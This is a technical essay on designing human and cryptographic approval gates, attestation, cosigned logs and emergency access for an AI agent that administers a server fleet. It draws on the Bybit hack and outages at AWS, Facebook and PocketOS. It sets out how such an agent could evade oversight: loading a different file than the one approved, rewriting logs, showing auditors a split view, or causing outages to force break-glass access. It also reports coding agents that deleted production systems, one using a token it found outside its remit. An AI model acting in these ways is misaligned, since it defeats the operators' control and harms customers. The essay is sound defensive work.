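In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean group. The money was in a multi-signature wallet, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that carries out a transaction only when enough named people sign it. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), the transaction that enabled the theft had valid signatures from three of the six signers.

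The signers used the Safe{Wallet} website to prepare and approve transactions. Richardson (2025), in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*, quotes the investigators' finding that someone replaced a harmless script on the site with a malicious one on 19 February, two days before the theft. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Sygnia, a security company Bybit had hired, traced the script to Safe's cloud storage and found copies in the signers' browsers, but at that stage had found no intrusion into Bybit's own systems.

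The attackers got in through the computer of a developer at Safe. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, written for the security company NCC Group, reconstruct what the script did:

1. It checked whether the wallet and the user were Bybit's. For everyone else, the site worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transaction that the signer meant to approve.
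3. It replaced the destination, the data and the type of operation.
4. It sent the replacement to the signer's own wallet device or program for signature.
5. It put the original transaction back on the page, with the signature for the replacement attached.

The next signer then received what looked like the original transaction. Rivas and colleagues infer that the website showed all the signers the transfer they expected.

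The replacement was a "delegate call", which runs another program's code with access to the wallet's own storage. The attackers' program had a function named `transfer`, like an ordinary payment, but instead of moving money it overwrote the stored address of the wallet's own code. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, so they no longer needed Bybit's signatures. The signers had approved a top-level operation, replacing the mechanism that checked their signatures, while believing they were moving funds between two of Bybit's wallets.

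Curvegrid reports that the attackers emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, which takes under three minutes at Ethereum's usual pace. They removed the malicious script two minutes after the fraudulent transaction, according to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Anyone who inspected the website after that would have found nothing wrong.

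If three signers each missed one bad transaction in twenty, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same one once in 8,000. But Bybit's signers all depended on the same script from one company, so the attackers only had to compromise that company's website.

A hardware wallet, a small device that holds a signing key and has its own screen, could have given each signer a second view. Rivas and colleagues show that some models would have displayed the operation type as 1 instead of 0. Others show nothing readable, so the owner has to sign blind. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Bybit's signers did not check the contents carefully, but even a careful signer might have let the change through, because the data was mostly a long string of digits and Bybit had legitimately used a delegate call the month before.

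Separate devices don't guarantee independence either, because an attacker can compromise several of them by impersonating one person their owners all trust. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* compares the theft with one at Radiant Capital in October 2024, which cost about $50 million. The attackers there began by posing as a former contractor and sending a file over Telegram, and they compromised several developers' computers. The computers displayed legitimate transactions while sending malicious ones to the hardware wallets, and neither manual review nor a simulation of the transaction revealed the difference.

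After the theft, Safe appears to have changed its server to reject any proposal whose signature doesn't match its data. This blocks the fifth step of the attack, though an attacker who controls the web page can still display false text. Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service to check transactions against fixed policies. Such a service would have to provide one of the required signatures, because Bybit's wallet accepted signed transactions no matter who submitted them, and the attackers submitted this one directly.

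### How often people refuse

Engineers also approve dangerous requests that they can plainly see. The best recent figures come from coding agents, which ask users for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

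Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better test includes requests known to be dangerous. The developer site Hyrax describes one that Anthropic ran. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, the separate model that judges actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

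These figures make the assumption of *p* = 0.05 look very optimistic. Independence matters little if neither witness is paying attention. If each person misses 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands, two people whose mistakes are independent will both miss 75 per cent of them. Adding one such person to the classifier would cut the share of missed commands only from 11 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

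Anthropic published the comparison to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also judging ordinary commands, and an engineer who receives two top-level requests a month will probably read them more carefully. According to Hyrax, users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Some of those rejections reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read a longer document when it arrives less often.

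For the fleet, these figures are a reason not to send engineers every administrative request, including the read-only ones that Microsoft's draft assigns to a witness. An operator can also measure its engineers' attention by mixing in planted requests that the gate will refuse whatever the engineer answers, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The operator needs a fairly large number of planted requests, because an engineer who misses 14 per cent of dangerous requests would still catch all of 20 planted ones about one time in twenty.

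### What an approval has to cover

An attentive engineer can still sign something that permits more than was on the screen. Microsoft's signature bundle contains only the first of the four parts that a safe approval needs:

| Part of the approval | Misuse that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hash of the exact operation | The agent shows the engineer one file and loads another |
| Target | The agent loads the approved file on hosts that the engineer never considered |
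| Fresh random value, or nonce | The agent loads the file again after someone has reversed the change |
| Expiry time | The agent holds an unused approval until circumstances have changed |

The engineer's signature has to cover all four together:

`Sign(key, Hash(operation) || target || nonce || expiry)`

If the engineer signed the hash and the target separately, the agent could combine one approval's hash with another's target. Each part also needs a fixed format, or the gate might read the end of one part as the start of the next.

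"Operation" has to include everything that determines the effect. Bybit's signers approved a call to an address, and the code at that address did the damage. In the fleet, a configuration file might load a second file by name. A hash of the first file covers the second file's name but not its contents, which the agent could change after the approval. The gate should insert the contents of every referenced file before it calculates the hash, or refuse files that refer to others.

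The same file can also do different things on different hosts. A setting that confines a network card on a host with recent firmware may have no effect on one with older firmware. Operators can guard against this by adding a hash of each host's current configuration to the approval, which then fails if the configuration has changed since the engineer reviewed it.

A signature cannot guarantee that the engineer saw the right text, so the fifth requirement is a trusted display. In the fleet's present design, the signing service sends the engineer both the text of the change and its hash. An attacker who took over the service could send harmless text with the hash of a dangerous file, and the engineer would sign, as Bybit's staff did. The engineer's device should therefore receive the full file, calculate the hash itself, and sign the hash of exactly what it displayed. Then anyone could deliver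 the file, even the agent.

The hosts currently accept any file with the signing service's signature, so an attacker who controls the service can bypass the engineer. The hosts need to require the engineer's own signature as well, so that the attacker needs both keys. Each host can check the engineer's signature against a list of engineers in its measured software.

The display has to be readable as well as genuine. A device that shows 400 lines of settings invites blind signing, while a summary written by the agent would make the display depend on the agent again. A fixed program on the device could write the summary instead, for example by listing only the lines that differ from the current configuration and marking any that give hardware access to memory. Rivas and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Bybit, whose wallet could call arbitrary programs although the exchange mostly needed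 simple transfers. A wallet limited to the necessary functions could have described every transaction in plain words. The fleet's narrow command for connecting a network card has the same advantage, because "connect card 2 to virtual machine 9 on host 17" describes the whole change.

### The gap between measurement and use

A machine witness's measurement applies only to the moment when the device made it. A host may hash the approved file at 14:00:00 and load it one second later. If the agent changes the file in between, the host will load the changed version even though the recorded hash was correct. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

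For a single file, the well-known remedy is for the host to copy the file into memory that the agent can't write to, then hash and load that copy. A running program is harder to protect, because the processor uses it continuously, and periodic checks like *Copilot*'s miss a change that an intruder makes and reverses between checks.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem on microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and appliances. It considers malware that alters a device's program, does its work and restores the original before the next check. For example, an electricity meter could send false readings all month and have the correct program back in place on the day of the inspection. Malware may not need to know the schedule, since it can erase itself when it detects an attestation request.

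More frequent checks are a poor answer. Hashing 4 kilobytes of program memory takes about 3.6 million processor cycles, or roughly half a second on a typical device. If the fastest malware needs a million cycles to come and go, the device can never run its ordinary program for longer than that between checks. The share of time left for useful work is then less than

`1 / (1 + 3.6) = 21.7%`

and faster malware would push it lower still.

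### RATA

RATA, the design by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, records when the program last changed. A small hardware circuit watches the wires between the processor and memory. It covers writes by the processor and also by devices with direct access to memory. RATA comes in two versions, and the simpler one needs a reliable clock:

1. Whenever anything writes to program memory, the circuit copies the current time into a reserved location there.
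2. Software can read that location but not change it. Any attempt to write to it resets the device.
3. When the verifier sends a challenge, the device computes a keyed hash over the whole of program memory, including the recorded time.
4. The verifier checks that the hash matches the expected program and that the recorded time is earlier than the start of the period it cares about.

Malware can restore the original program but can't conceal that it did so, because restoring the program is itself a write. Reprogramming the chip through a cable doesn't help the attacker either, since the circuit updates the record at every restart.

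Many cheap devices have no reliable clock, so after any change to program memory, the circuit in the second version instead stores the challenge from the verifier's next genuine request. The verifier logs when it sent each challenge. If the stored challenge is still the one from Monday, the program hasn't changed since Monday's check. The device has to authenticate each request, because otherwise malware could alter the program and then resend Monday's challenge to restore the old record.

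The version of RATA with a clock needs 1.4 per cent more logic and registers than the original processor, and the version without one needs 3.8 per cent more logic and 4.8 per cent more registers. The researchers used automatic tools to prove that the circuits follow their specification, and proved that the whole design is secure if the underlying attestation method is. RATA can also save time when the record shows no change, because the device can then attest only the 32-byte record, which is about ten times faster than hashing 4 kilobytes.

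An operator can't use RATA on a server, because it protects program memory on chips that run code directly from that memory, and it doesn't cover data. A server's hypervisor runs from ordinary memory, and the agent's configuration file is data. The principle could still be useful for a server's firmware. A platform root of trust that already intercepts every write to the flash chip could keep a protected record of when the last write happened. A verifier could then check when the firmware changed as well as what it contains.

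### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a general plan for cloud servers. It is a public draft from May by the research organisation MITRE and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. It covers programs inside TEEs and adds regular checks to the usual launch report on three layers: the hardware and firmware, the software image, and the behaviour of the running system.

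A gatherer inside the TEE collects evidence. An appraiser compares it with approved values and gives a verdict of pass, alert or fail for each layer. A publisher sends signed verdicts to the organisation's validator, which can then cut off network traffic or withdraw encryption keys.

The draft puts the appraiser inside the TEE or next to it, because checking a kernel may involve gigabytes of memory that would be slow to send and might reveal secrets. This makes the appraiser somewhat less independent, because it shares a machine with the software it checks. On AMD processors the appraiser can run at VMPL-0, with the workload at a lower level, which is much better than sharing a kernel. Spina and colleagues also recommend including a hash of the appraiser's own policy in the evidence, since an appraiser with a false policy could sign false passes with full authority.

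The draft leaves the interval between checks open, but it must be adjustable, and the publisher must state it with the results so that validators know how old the evidence may be. If a machine stops reporting, the draft recommends marking it as failed after twice that interval. Validators should also be able to request an immediate check, for example after a warning about a new attack. A failure cancels every earlier assurance about the machine, and the draft recommends replacing the machine instead of repairing it.

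Suppose an operator checks every 60 seconds. A lasting change can happen at any moment between two checks, and if it happens *t* seconds after one check, it stays unseen for 60 − *t* seconds. When all moments are equally likely, the average is

`(60 + 0) / 2 = 30 seconds`

and the maximum is 60 seconds, plus the time that the check itself takes. A change that lasts only five seconds has a 5 in 60 chance of coinciding with a check, so the checks will miss it eleven times out of twelve. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid them every time.

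A silent machine keeps its good standing for up to 120 seconds. The draft also suggests that a program's identity credentials may last two to three times the interval. An altered program could renew its credentials just before the check that exposes it and keep them for another 180 seconds, until four minutes after the change, unless the validator revokes them early. These delays are acceptable for many kinds of data but too long for an operation that can disable the appraiser. A gate should therefore request an immediate check before each top-level operation, although that check covers only what happened before it.

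### A publisher that lies

Spina and colleagues devote a short section to a publisher that an attacker controls. It might hold back failures, resend old passes or alter results. The draft has three defences:

- The publisher doesn't hold the TEE's signing keys, so it can't forge attestation evidence.
- The validator treats a machine as untrusted if it receives no signed message within a set time.
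- Verdicts also go to a public log that allows only additions, so anyone can compare the log with what the publisher sent.

Each message also contains a number that increases every time, and the validator rejects any number it has already passed. This stops the publisher from resending an old passing result. The count starts again when the machine restarts, so the validator must discard earlier results and require a complete new check.

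The first defence can fail because the publisher signs the messages that carry the verdict with its own key. An attacker who controls the publisher could therefore sign a false pass. The validator can prevent this by also checking the appraiser's signature, but a developer reading the draft could easily verify only the publisher's.

The log has a similar weakness. Spina and colleagues claim that any mismatch would prove publicly that the publisher lied, but a publisher that writes the log entries itself can put the same false verdict in both places. The appraiser has to write to the log directly, and somebody has to check for mismatches. Everyone also has to see the same log, and the log operator's promise is not enough to ensure that.

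### Rewriting a hash-chained log

Many audit logs, including the one in Microsoft's draft, are hash chains, built in the same way as the values in a TPM's registers:

`h_n = Hash(h_(n−1) || record_n)`

If someone changes record 500, *h*₅₀₀ changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change.

Without such a copy, the chain doesn't protect against whoever controls the log. That person can change record 500, recalculate all the later hashes and present a consistent chain. An ordinary processor can calculate about a million short hashes a second, so rewriting even a long log is quick. A signature on the latest hash doesn't help if the same person holds the signing key. The agent has administrator rights on most servers in the fleet, so a log kept on one of them would be no safer than the records that coding agents can already edit.

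The controller can also create a split view by keeping two logs. The auditor sees one that omits the agent's configuration, while the hosts see one that includes it with a valid approval. Each log is internally consistent, so the fraud can be detected only by comparing the two.

Outside cosigners prevent both. A cosigner is an independent server that remembers the latest state of the log and signs a new state only if it extends the old one. Modern logs make this cheap by storing entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single root hash covers every entry. Cosigning takes four steps:

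1. The log sends the cosigner its new size and root hash, with a short proof that the new tree contains the old one unchanged.
2. The cosigner checks the proof against the size and root hash that it stored last time.
3. If the proof fails, the cosigner refuses to sign. A genuine mismatch is also evidence against the log.
4. If the proof succeeds, the cosigner stores the new values and then signs them.

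The proofs stay short because the tree doubles in size with every level. In a log with a billion entries, proving that one approval is included takes about 30 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte.

Hosts then accept an approval only with proof that it is in the log and signatures on the root from *k* of *n* cosigners. To maintain a split view, the log's controller needs *k* signatures on each version. Any two groups of *k* share at least 2*k* − *n* members, who would each have to sign two conflicting histories. With *n* = 7 and *k* = 5, the overlap is at least three, so an attacker who controls two cosigners can't split the log. The system also keeps working when any two cosigners are offline. With *k* = 3, the two groups might have no members in common, and the controller could show each group a different log without any cosigner signing both.

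### CoSi, CHAINIAC and logs in use

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2016) tested how many cosigners a system could support. Their protocol, CoSi, appears in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. The witnesses form a tree, and each one checks a statement before adding its part to a shared signature. Witness *i* has a secret key *x*ᵢ and a public key *X*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*G*, where *G* is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, and it also picks a fresh secret number *v*ᵢ. For a statement *S*, the tree computes

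```
V = sum of v_i·G
e = Hash(V || S)
r = sum of (v_i − e·x_i)
```

and anyone can verify the result by checking that

`V = r·G + e·(sum of X_i)`

The signature is therefore about the size of one person's, plus a list of absent witnesses, and verifying it takes one calculation instead of thousands. In the prototype, more than 8,000 witnesses cosigned a statement in under two seconds.

CoSi's signature method is no longer safe. In *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures*, Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues (2019) described practical ways to forge signatures in CoSi and several similar schemes when an attacker can run many signing sessions at once. They also proposed a replacement, with a security proof, that let 16,384 signers produce a signature in about two seconds, so the speed Syta and colleagues reported is still attainable. A fleet with seven cosigners needs neither method,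 because seven separate signatures of a common type take only 448 bytes.

CoSi's witnesses confirm that they have seen a statement and found no obvious error, so the statement isn't secret, but it may still be false. Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017) gave the witnesses more to check in *CHAINIAC*, a system for software updates. Its witness servers verify that enough developers have approved a release. Some also build the program from the published source code and compare the result with the file users will receive. The servers cosign the release and add it to a log only after these checks.

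CHAINIAC took an average of five minutes per release for individual Debian Linux packages, and 20 seconds to update the combined record of all packages. In a simulation with data from PyPI, the main library of Python packages, users got security comparable to checking every update themselves, with about a fifth of the network traffic. Five minutes would add little time to a new hypervisor release, which reviewers may study for a week.

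This kind of check would help with the fleet's build server. If two companies build the release on their own machines and get the same file, the agent can't have inserted anything through one build server. The method requires a build process that gives identical results every time, which many programs still lack. The builders should also use different compilers where those compilers can produce identical output, since a corrupted compiler used by both could insert the same flaw on every machine.

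Public logs of this type already operate. Spina and colleagues name Rekor, the log of the Sigstore project, which records signatures on open-source software. Sigsum, another open-source system, has built-in cosigners. A user submits a signed hash, the log adds it to a Merkle tree, and outside witnesses cosign the new root. The user then stores the proof beside the file. A host can check the proof offline against a policy that lists the acceptable witnesses and how many must cosign. Since the log contains hashes, not files, the fleet's operator could publish a record of every approved configuration without revealing its contents.

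The cosigners should share as few causes of failure as possible. Seven cosigners in one cloud account fail together if somebody steals that account's password, and seven that run the same program share its bugs. The operator could ask a customer, an auditor and a university to run some of them, on different hardware and with different software where possible. The agent must not administer any of them. Someone outside the operations team should also compare the log with the hosts' measurements every day, because the cosigners don't check whether the approvals in the log are safe.

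## Delay, outages and emergency access

The fleet's hosts now wait for an engineer, a signing service and five cosigners before they load a new configuration. This delay is a security problem because an operator who finds it too long will switch the gate off or leave a way around it.

### Machine time and human time

Software can check an agent's request within milliseconds. Microsoft claims that its toolkit completes 99 per cent of policy checks in under 0.1 milliseconds, though that figure covers only evaluating the rules. When agents on different machines exchange messages, Microsoft expects each exchange to take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly for checking signatures and crossing the network. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes a control layer that examines each action an agent proposes before it is carried out. Over 10,000 simulated requests, the layer took a median of 12.4 milliseconds,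 including 6.8 to evaluate the written policy.

Measurements of how long human approval takes are harder to find. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design in which several supervisors approve a robot's riskier actions, predicts that waiting for the supervisors will take longer than the cryptography, and suggests a small user study to estimate the wait. For now, the deadlines designers set roughly indicate how long they expect people to take.

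| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| Policy rules in Microsoft's toolkit | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Whole check in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | 12.4 milliseconds (median), 21.7 (95th percentile) |
| Making and verifying a TEE report, as Jin and colleagues measured it | About 103 milliseconds |
| Person entering a code under NIST's out-of-band procedure | Up to 10 minutes |
| Azure customer answering a Customer Lockbox request | Up to 4 days |

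An engineer who answers in ten minutes takes about 48,000 times as long as the median check in the second row. Many jobs can tolerate that delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people who run agents and found that 66 per cent allow response times of minutes or longer, and another 17 per cent set no explicit limit. Some interviewees reported that agents taking minutes still finished ten times faster than people. If a job takes a person 100 minutes and an agent 10, the agent is still five times faster after a ten-minute wait for approval. The survey was about ordinary background work, though, and a wait that nobody notices in processing an insurance form is harmful when customers can't reach their servers.

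### How many requests need a person

The wait also depends on how many other requests the engineer has to read. Suppose the fleet agent performs 5,000 actions a day, and each review takes ten minutes:

| Share classed as top-level | Requests per day | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 83 hours |
| 1% | 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.1% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 0.01% | One every two days | 5 minutes on average |

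Requiring two engineers doubles the last column. Queues make things worse well before the engineer runs out of time. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard formula gives the average time from request to answer as

`T = s / (1 − u)`

where *s* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the working day that reviews fill. With 24 requests in an eight-hour day, *u* is 50 per cent and an answer takes 20 minutes. With 43 requests, it takes about an hour and a half. At 50 the queue grows every day.

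Most of the delay comes from how actions are classified. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one list of rules forbids actions, a second allows low-risk ones automatically, and everything else goes to a person. Each new tool the agent receives therefore adds to the engineer's queue until somebody classifies it. Coarse categories delay safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

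*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests several ways to interrupt people less. One good way is to batch related actions, as the fleet already does by putting forty hosts in one request. The guide also suggests automatically approving kinds of action that users always approve. This is dangerous at the top level, because a perfect approval record may only mean that the engineer has stopped reading. Switching an action to automatic approval should need a witness, like any other relabelling of an action.

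Approving a request early avoids some waiting, and a person still makes the decision. *ZeroGate* (2026) gives the example of a team that finishes a report before its release time. The file, destination and account are already known, so someone can approve the upload in advance. At release, the gate checks that the request still matches the approval and that the approval hasn't been used. Any change to the file requires a new approval. The measured gain was a shorter final step, not a faster workflow overall. For the fleet, early approval would let an engineer review Saturday night's change on Thursday afternoon, when there is time to think and a colleague to ask.

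### Automated witnesses and rare operations

Supporters of automated witnesses argue that an engineer who has to make fifty decisions a day for an agent will get tired and make poor ones. The classifier that Anthropic tested blocked many more dangerous commands than people did. Delay can also be dangerous, for example when the request is for an urgent security fix to the hypervisor.

The usual reply to concerns about delay is that top-level operations are rare. If the agent needs a new hypervisor configuration twice a month, the engineer spends twenty minutes a month on requests, and a faster witness would save almost no time.

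Whether the reply works depends on why the list of top-level operations is short. An operator can make these operations look rare by leaving the administrative flag off, but this only hides the risk from the engineer. Replacing configuration files with a narrow command that cannot leave a network card unconfined also shortens the list, and it removes the risk. The argument for human witnesses is therefore strongest in a fleet that has already removed most of its top-level authority.

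When requests are rare, engineers get out of practice at handling them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which sets out what evidence should support claims about an agent's autonomy, treats approval latency as something to measure. When an agent hands work to a person, the paper separates the time to acknowledge the handoff from the time to take competent control. An engineer may answer the phone in one minute but need another thirty to remember how the network cards work.

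An automated check can save some of that time if it runs first and can reject cards but not approve them. It would reject an unconfined card in milliseconds, and the engineer would read only the cards that passed.

### Approval rules after outages

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added a second-person check after an incident involving an agent, although the company and its critics disagree about the cause. One of AWS's systems was down for 13 hours in December 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, adds that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment.

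Amazon replied that a misconfigured role caused the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The company said it affected one service, a cost-tracking tool, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

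These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can choose a destructive action and a badly configured role can let it succeed. Amazon's remedy, "mandatory peer review for production access", would help in both cases. But as The Stack pointed out, AWS did not specify who counts as a peer. If the engineer who started the agent could also review its work, the rule would not require anyone else to check it.

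A dispute followed in March 2026 over AI's role in outages on Amazon's retail site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four severe incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times had seen an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and a later version without those words. CNBC reported a plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical systems. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated wiki. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes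 (Fortune, 2026).

NDTV, citing Business Insider, nevertheless reported a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. Both statements can be true if the rule covered every change to those systems, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Covering every change is also the better rule for a gate, because a command that an engineer pastes from an agent looks the same as one the engineer typed.

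PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in 2026 to a coding agent that was working on something else. According to the founder's account in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to delete the database and its backups in nine seconds. An engineer watching the screen could hardly have reacted in time, so any useful check had to happen before the command ran.

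The database was on the cloud platform Railway. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the request used a valid token with access to the customer's whole account, and that Railway's API carried it out immediately. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour grace period. Narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the set-up process steered people towards broad ones. Railway recovered the data.

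Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* blames the token's broad permissions, the missing confirmation step, backups stored with live data, and the customer's failure to require human approval for irreversible commands.

Railway extended the 48-hour grace period to every deletion instead of requiring a second approver. This is arguably the better remedy for deletion, since it adds no wait and works even if everyone approved the mistake. It would do little for the fleet's configuration file, because reading another customer's memory can't be undone. The operator could instead delay each top-level change by 48 hours and let any engineer cancel it in that time. On its own, that rule would let a change take effect simply because nobody cancelled it, so the delay should come after an approval.

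### Quorums

A gate that needs a particular engineer stops working when that engineer is on a plane. If each of *n* witnesses is available with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least *k* can answer is

`P = sum, for i = k to n, of C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i)`

where *C(n, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* witnesses from *n*. For two of three witnesses who are each available 90 per cent of the time, this is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2 per cent. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker controls enough witnesses to open the gate, with the probability of compromise, here 1 per cent, in place of *p*.

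| Quorum | Can act, independent absences | Can act, with a shared absence | Attacker can open it, independent compromises | Attacker can open it, with a shared compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 88.2% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 79.4% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 97.2% | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Requiring approval from both of two engineers makes the gate safe but blocks it almost a fifth of the time. Letting any two of three engineers approve cuts that to under 3 per cent but triples a very small risk of compromise. Requiring three of five lowers both the blockage rate and the risk compared with two of three, but a third engineer has to spend time reading, and approval has to wait for the third-fastest reply.

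The two "shared" columns add events that affect every witness at once. In one, something such as a phone network failure makes all the witnesses unavailable 2 per cent of the time, which roughly triples the chance that three of five can't act. In the other, an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of compromising all the witnesses together, perhaps through the program that displays their requests. This raises the chance that an attacker can open the gate about a hundredfold. Five engineers in one city also sleep at the same hours, so adding a sixth in another time zone may help more than adding two in the same office.

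If a system requires every key holder to take part, one lost key can block access. The International Association for Cryptologic Research held its 2025 election with a system in which three trustees each kept part of the decryption key, and counting the votes required all three parts. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee irretrievably lost his part, so the association had to void the election. Turner, writing for the technology site Digit, reports that it then adopted a two-of-three rule and clearer written procedures. If each trustee has a 1 per cent chance of losing a key, the old rule fails about 3 per cent of the time and the new one about 0.03 per cent. However, the new rule also lets two dishonest trustees decrypt individual votes, which the old rule prevented.

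### Facebook's outage of October 2021

A quorum doesn't help if the engineers can't reach the gate. When Facebook went offline for about six hours on 4 October 2021, the network its engineers kept for such emergencies also failed.

Facebook (2021) published its own account the next day. During routine maintenance, an engineer or tool issued a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command instead took down every connection in it. Facebook's program for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but it had a bug.

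The smaller sites that answered DNS queries, which turn web names into numerical addresses, then lost contact with the data centres. Facebook had designed these sites to treat the lost contact as a sign of a bad connection and stop advertising their addresses to the rest of the internet, and they all did so at once. The DNS servers still worked, but nobody could find them, and many of the company's internal repair tools depended on them.

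Both the primary and the out-of-band network access were down, so Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access. Engineers had to activate special access procedures before they could work on the machines. They then restored services gradually, because power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at some sites and a sudden return could have caused new failures. Regular drills, in which the company takes a whole data centre or region offline, had prepared them for this gradual restoration.

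Facebook defended the trade-off, judging that greater everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. Outside experts quoted by Communications of the ACM were more critical, and one found it alarming that so much could fail because of a single audit tool. Facebook did not explain in its published account why the out-of-band network also failed, and a company spokesman declined to add to that account.

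The case shows that the definition of an out-of-band channel should also require it to work when the main network is down. A channel that the agent cannot touch may still share cables, name servers or a login system with that network. The fleet's operator should test for this by disconnecting the main network during a drill and checking whether the engineer can still receive a request, sign it and get the result to one host.

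A closed gate does less damage than Facebook's backbone outage did, because hosts keep running with their current configuration and only changes have to wait. But if that configuration is causing the problem, the fix has to wait too.

### Emergency access

Emergency access, often called "break glass", is a prepared and logged way to act when the normal gate is unavailable. In the fleet, it might work like this:

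1. The operator creates a separate emergency key in two parts and seals them in tamper-evident envelopes, in two safes under the control of different teams. A broken seal is visible even when every alarm is offline.
2. Two engineers open the envelopes and connect to a host over a second channel, such as a cable in the data centre, from a laptop that the agent has never managed.
3. The host accepts the key for one hour by its own clock. Expiry can't depend on a central server, because that server may be part of the outage.
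4. The host records every command locally and uploads the record when the network returns.
5. Within a day, someone who took no part compares the record with the state of the hosts, and the operator replaces both parts of the key.

An attacker will target emergency access because it has to work without most of the other protections. The signing service may be down and the cosigners unreachable, so the host must accept a change that has passed through neither. The engineers are in a hurry, and few people know what normal use looks like. Apple avoided the problem by leaving emergency debugging out of its servers.

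An attacker can also create the emergency deliberately. The fleet agent cannot forge the engineer's approval, but it may be able to overload the network that carries it. After an hour of failed requests, the engineers open the safes, and if they type the key into a machine that the agent administers, the agent gains the access that the gate had blocked. After repeated small outages, the engineers could also start opening the envelopes sooner each time.

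The best protection is to restrict what the emergency key can do. The key could allow a host only to return to one of a few previously approved configurations. That would undo most bad changes, and a thief could not use the key to load a new file. The operator needs to prune the list of approved configurations regularly, because an old one may have a newly discovered flaw, like the older firmware that AMD's processors still accepted. The operator should also investigate every emergency as a possible attack, even when it has an innocent explanation, and no agent should be able to declare an emergency.

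The drills have to use the real envelopes, because a sealed key may have expired, the hosts may no longer accept it after an update, or one half of it may be missing, as happened to the cryptographers when they came to count the votes.
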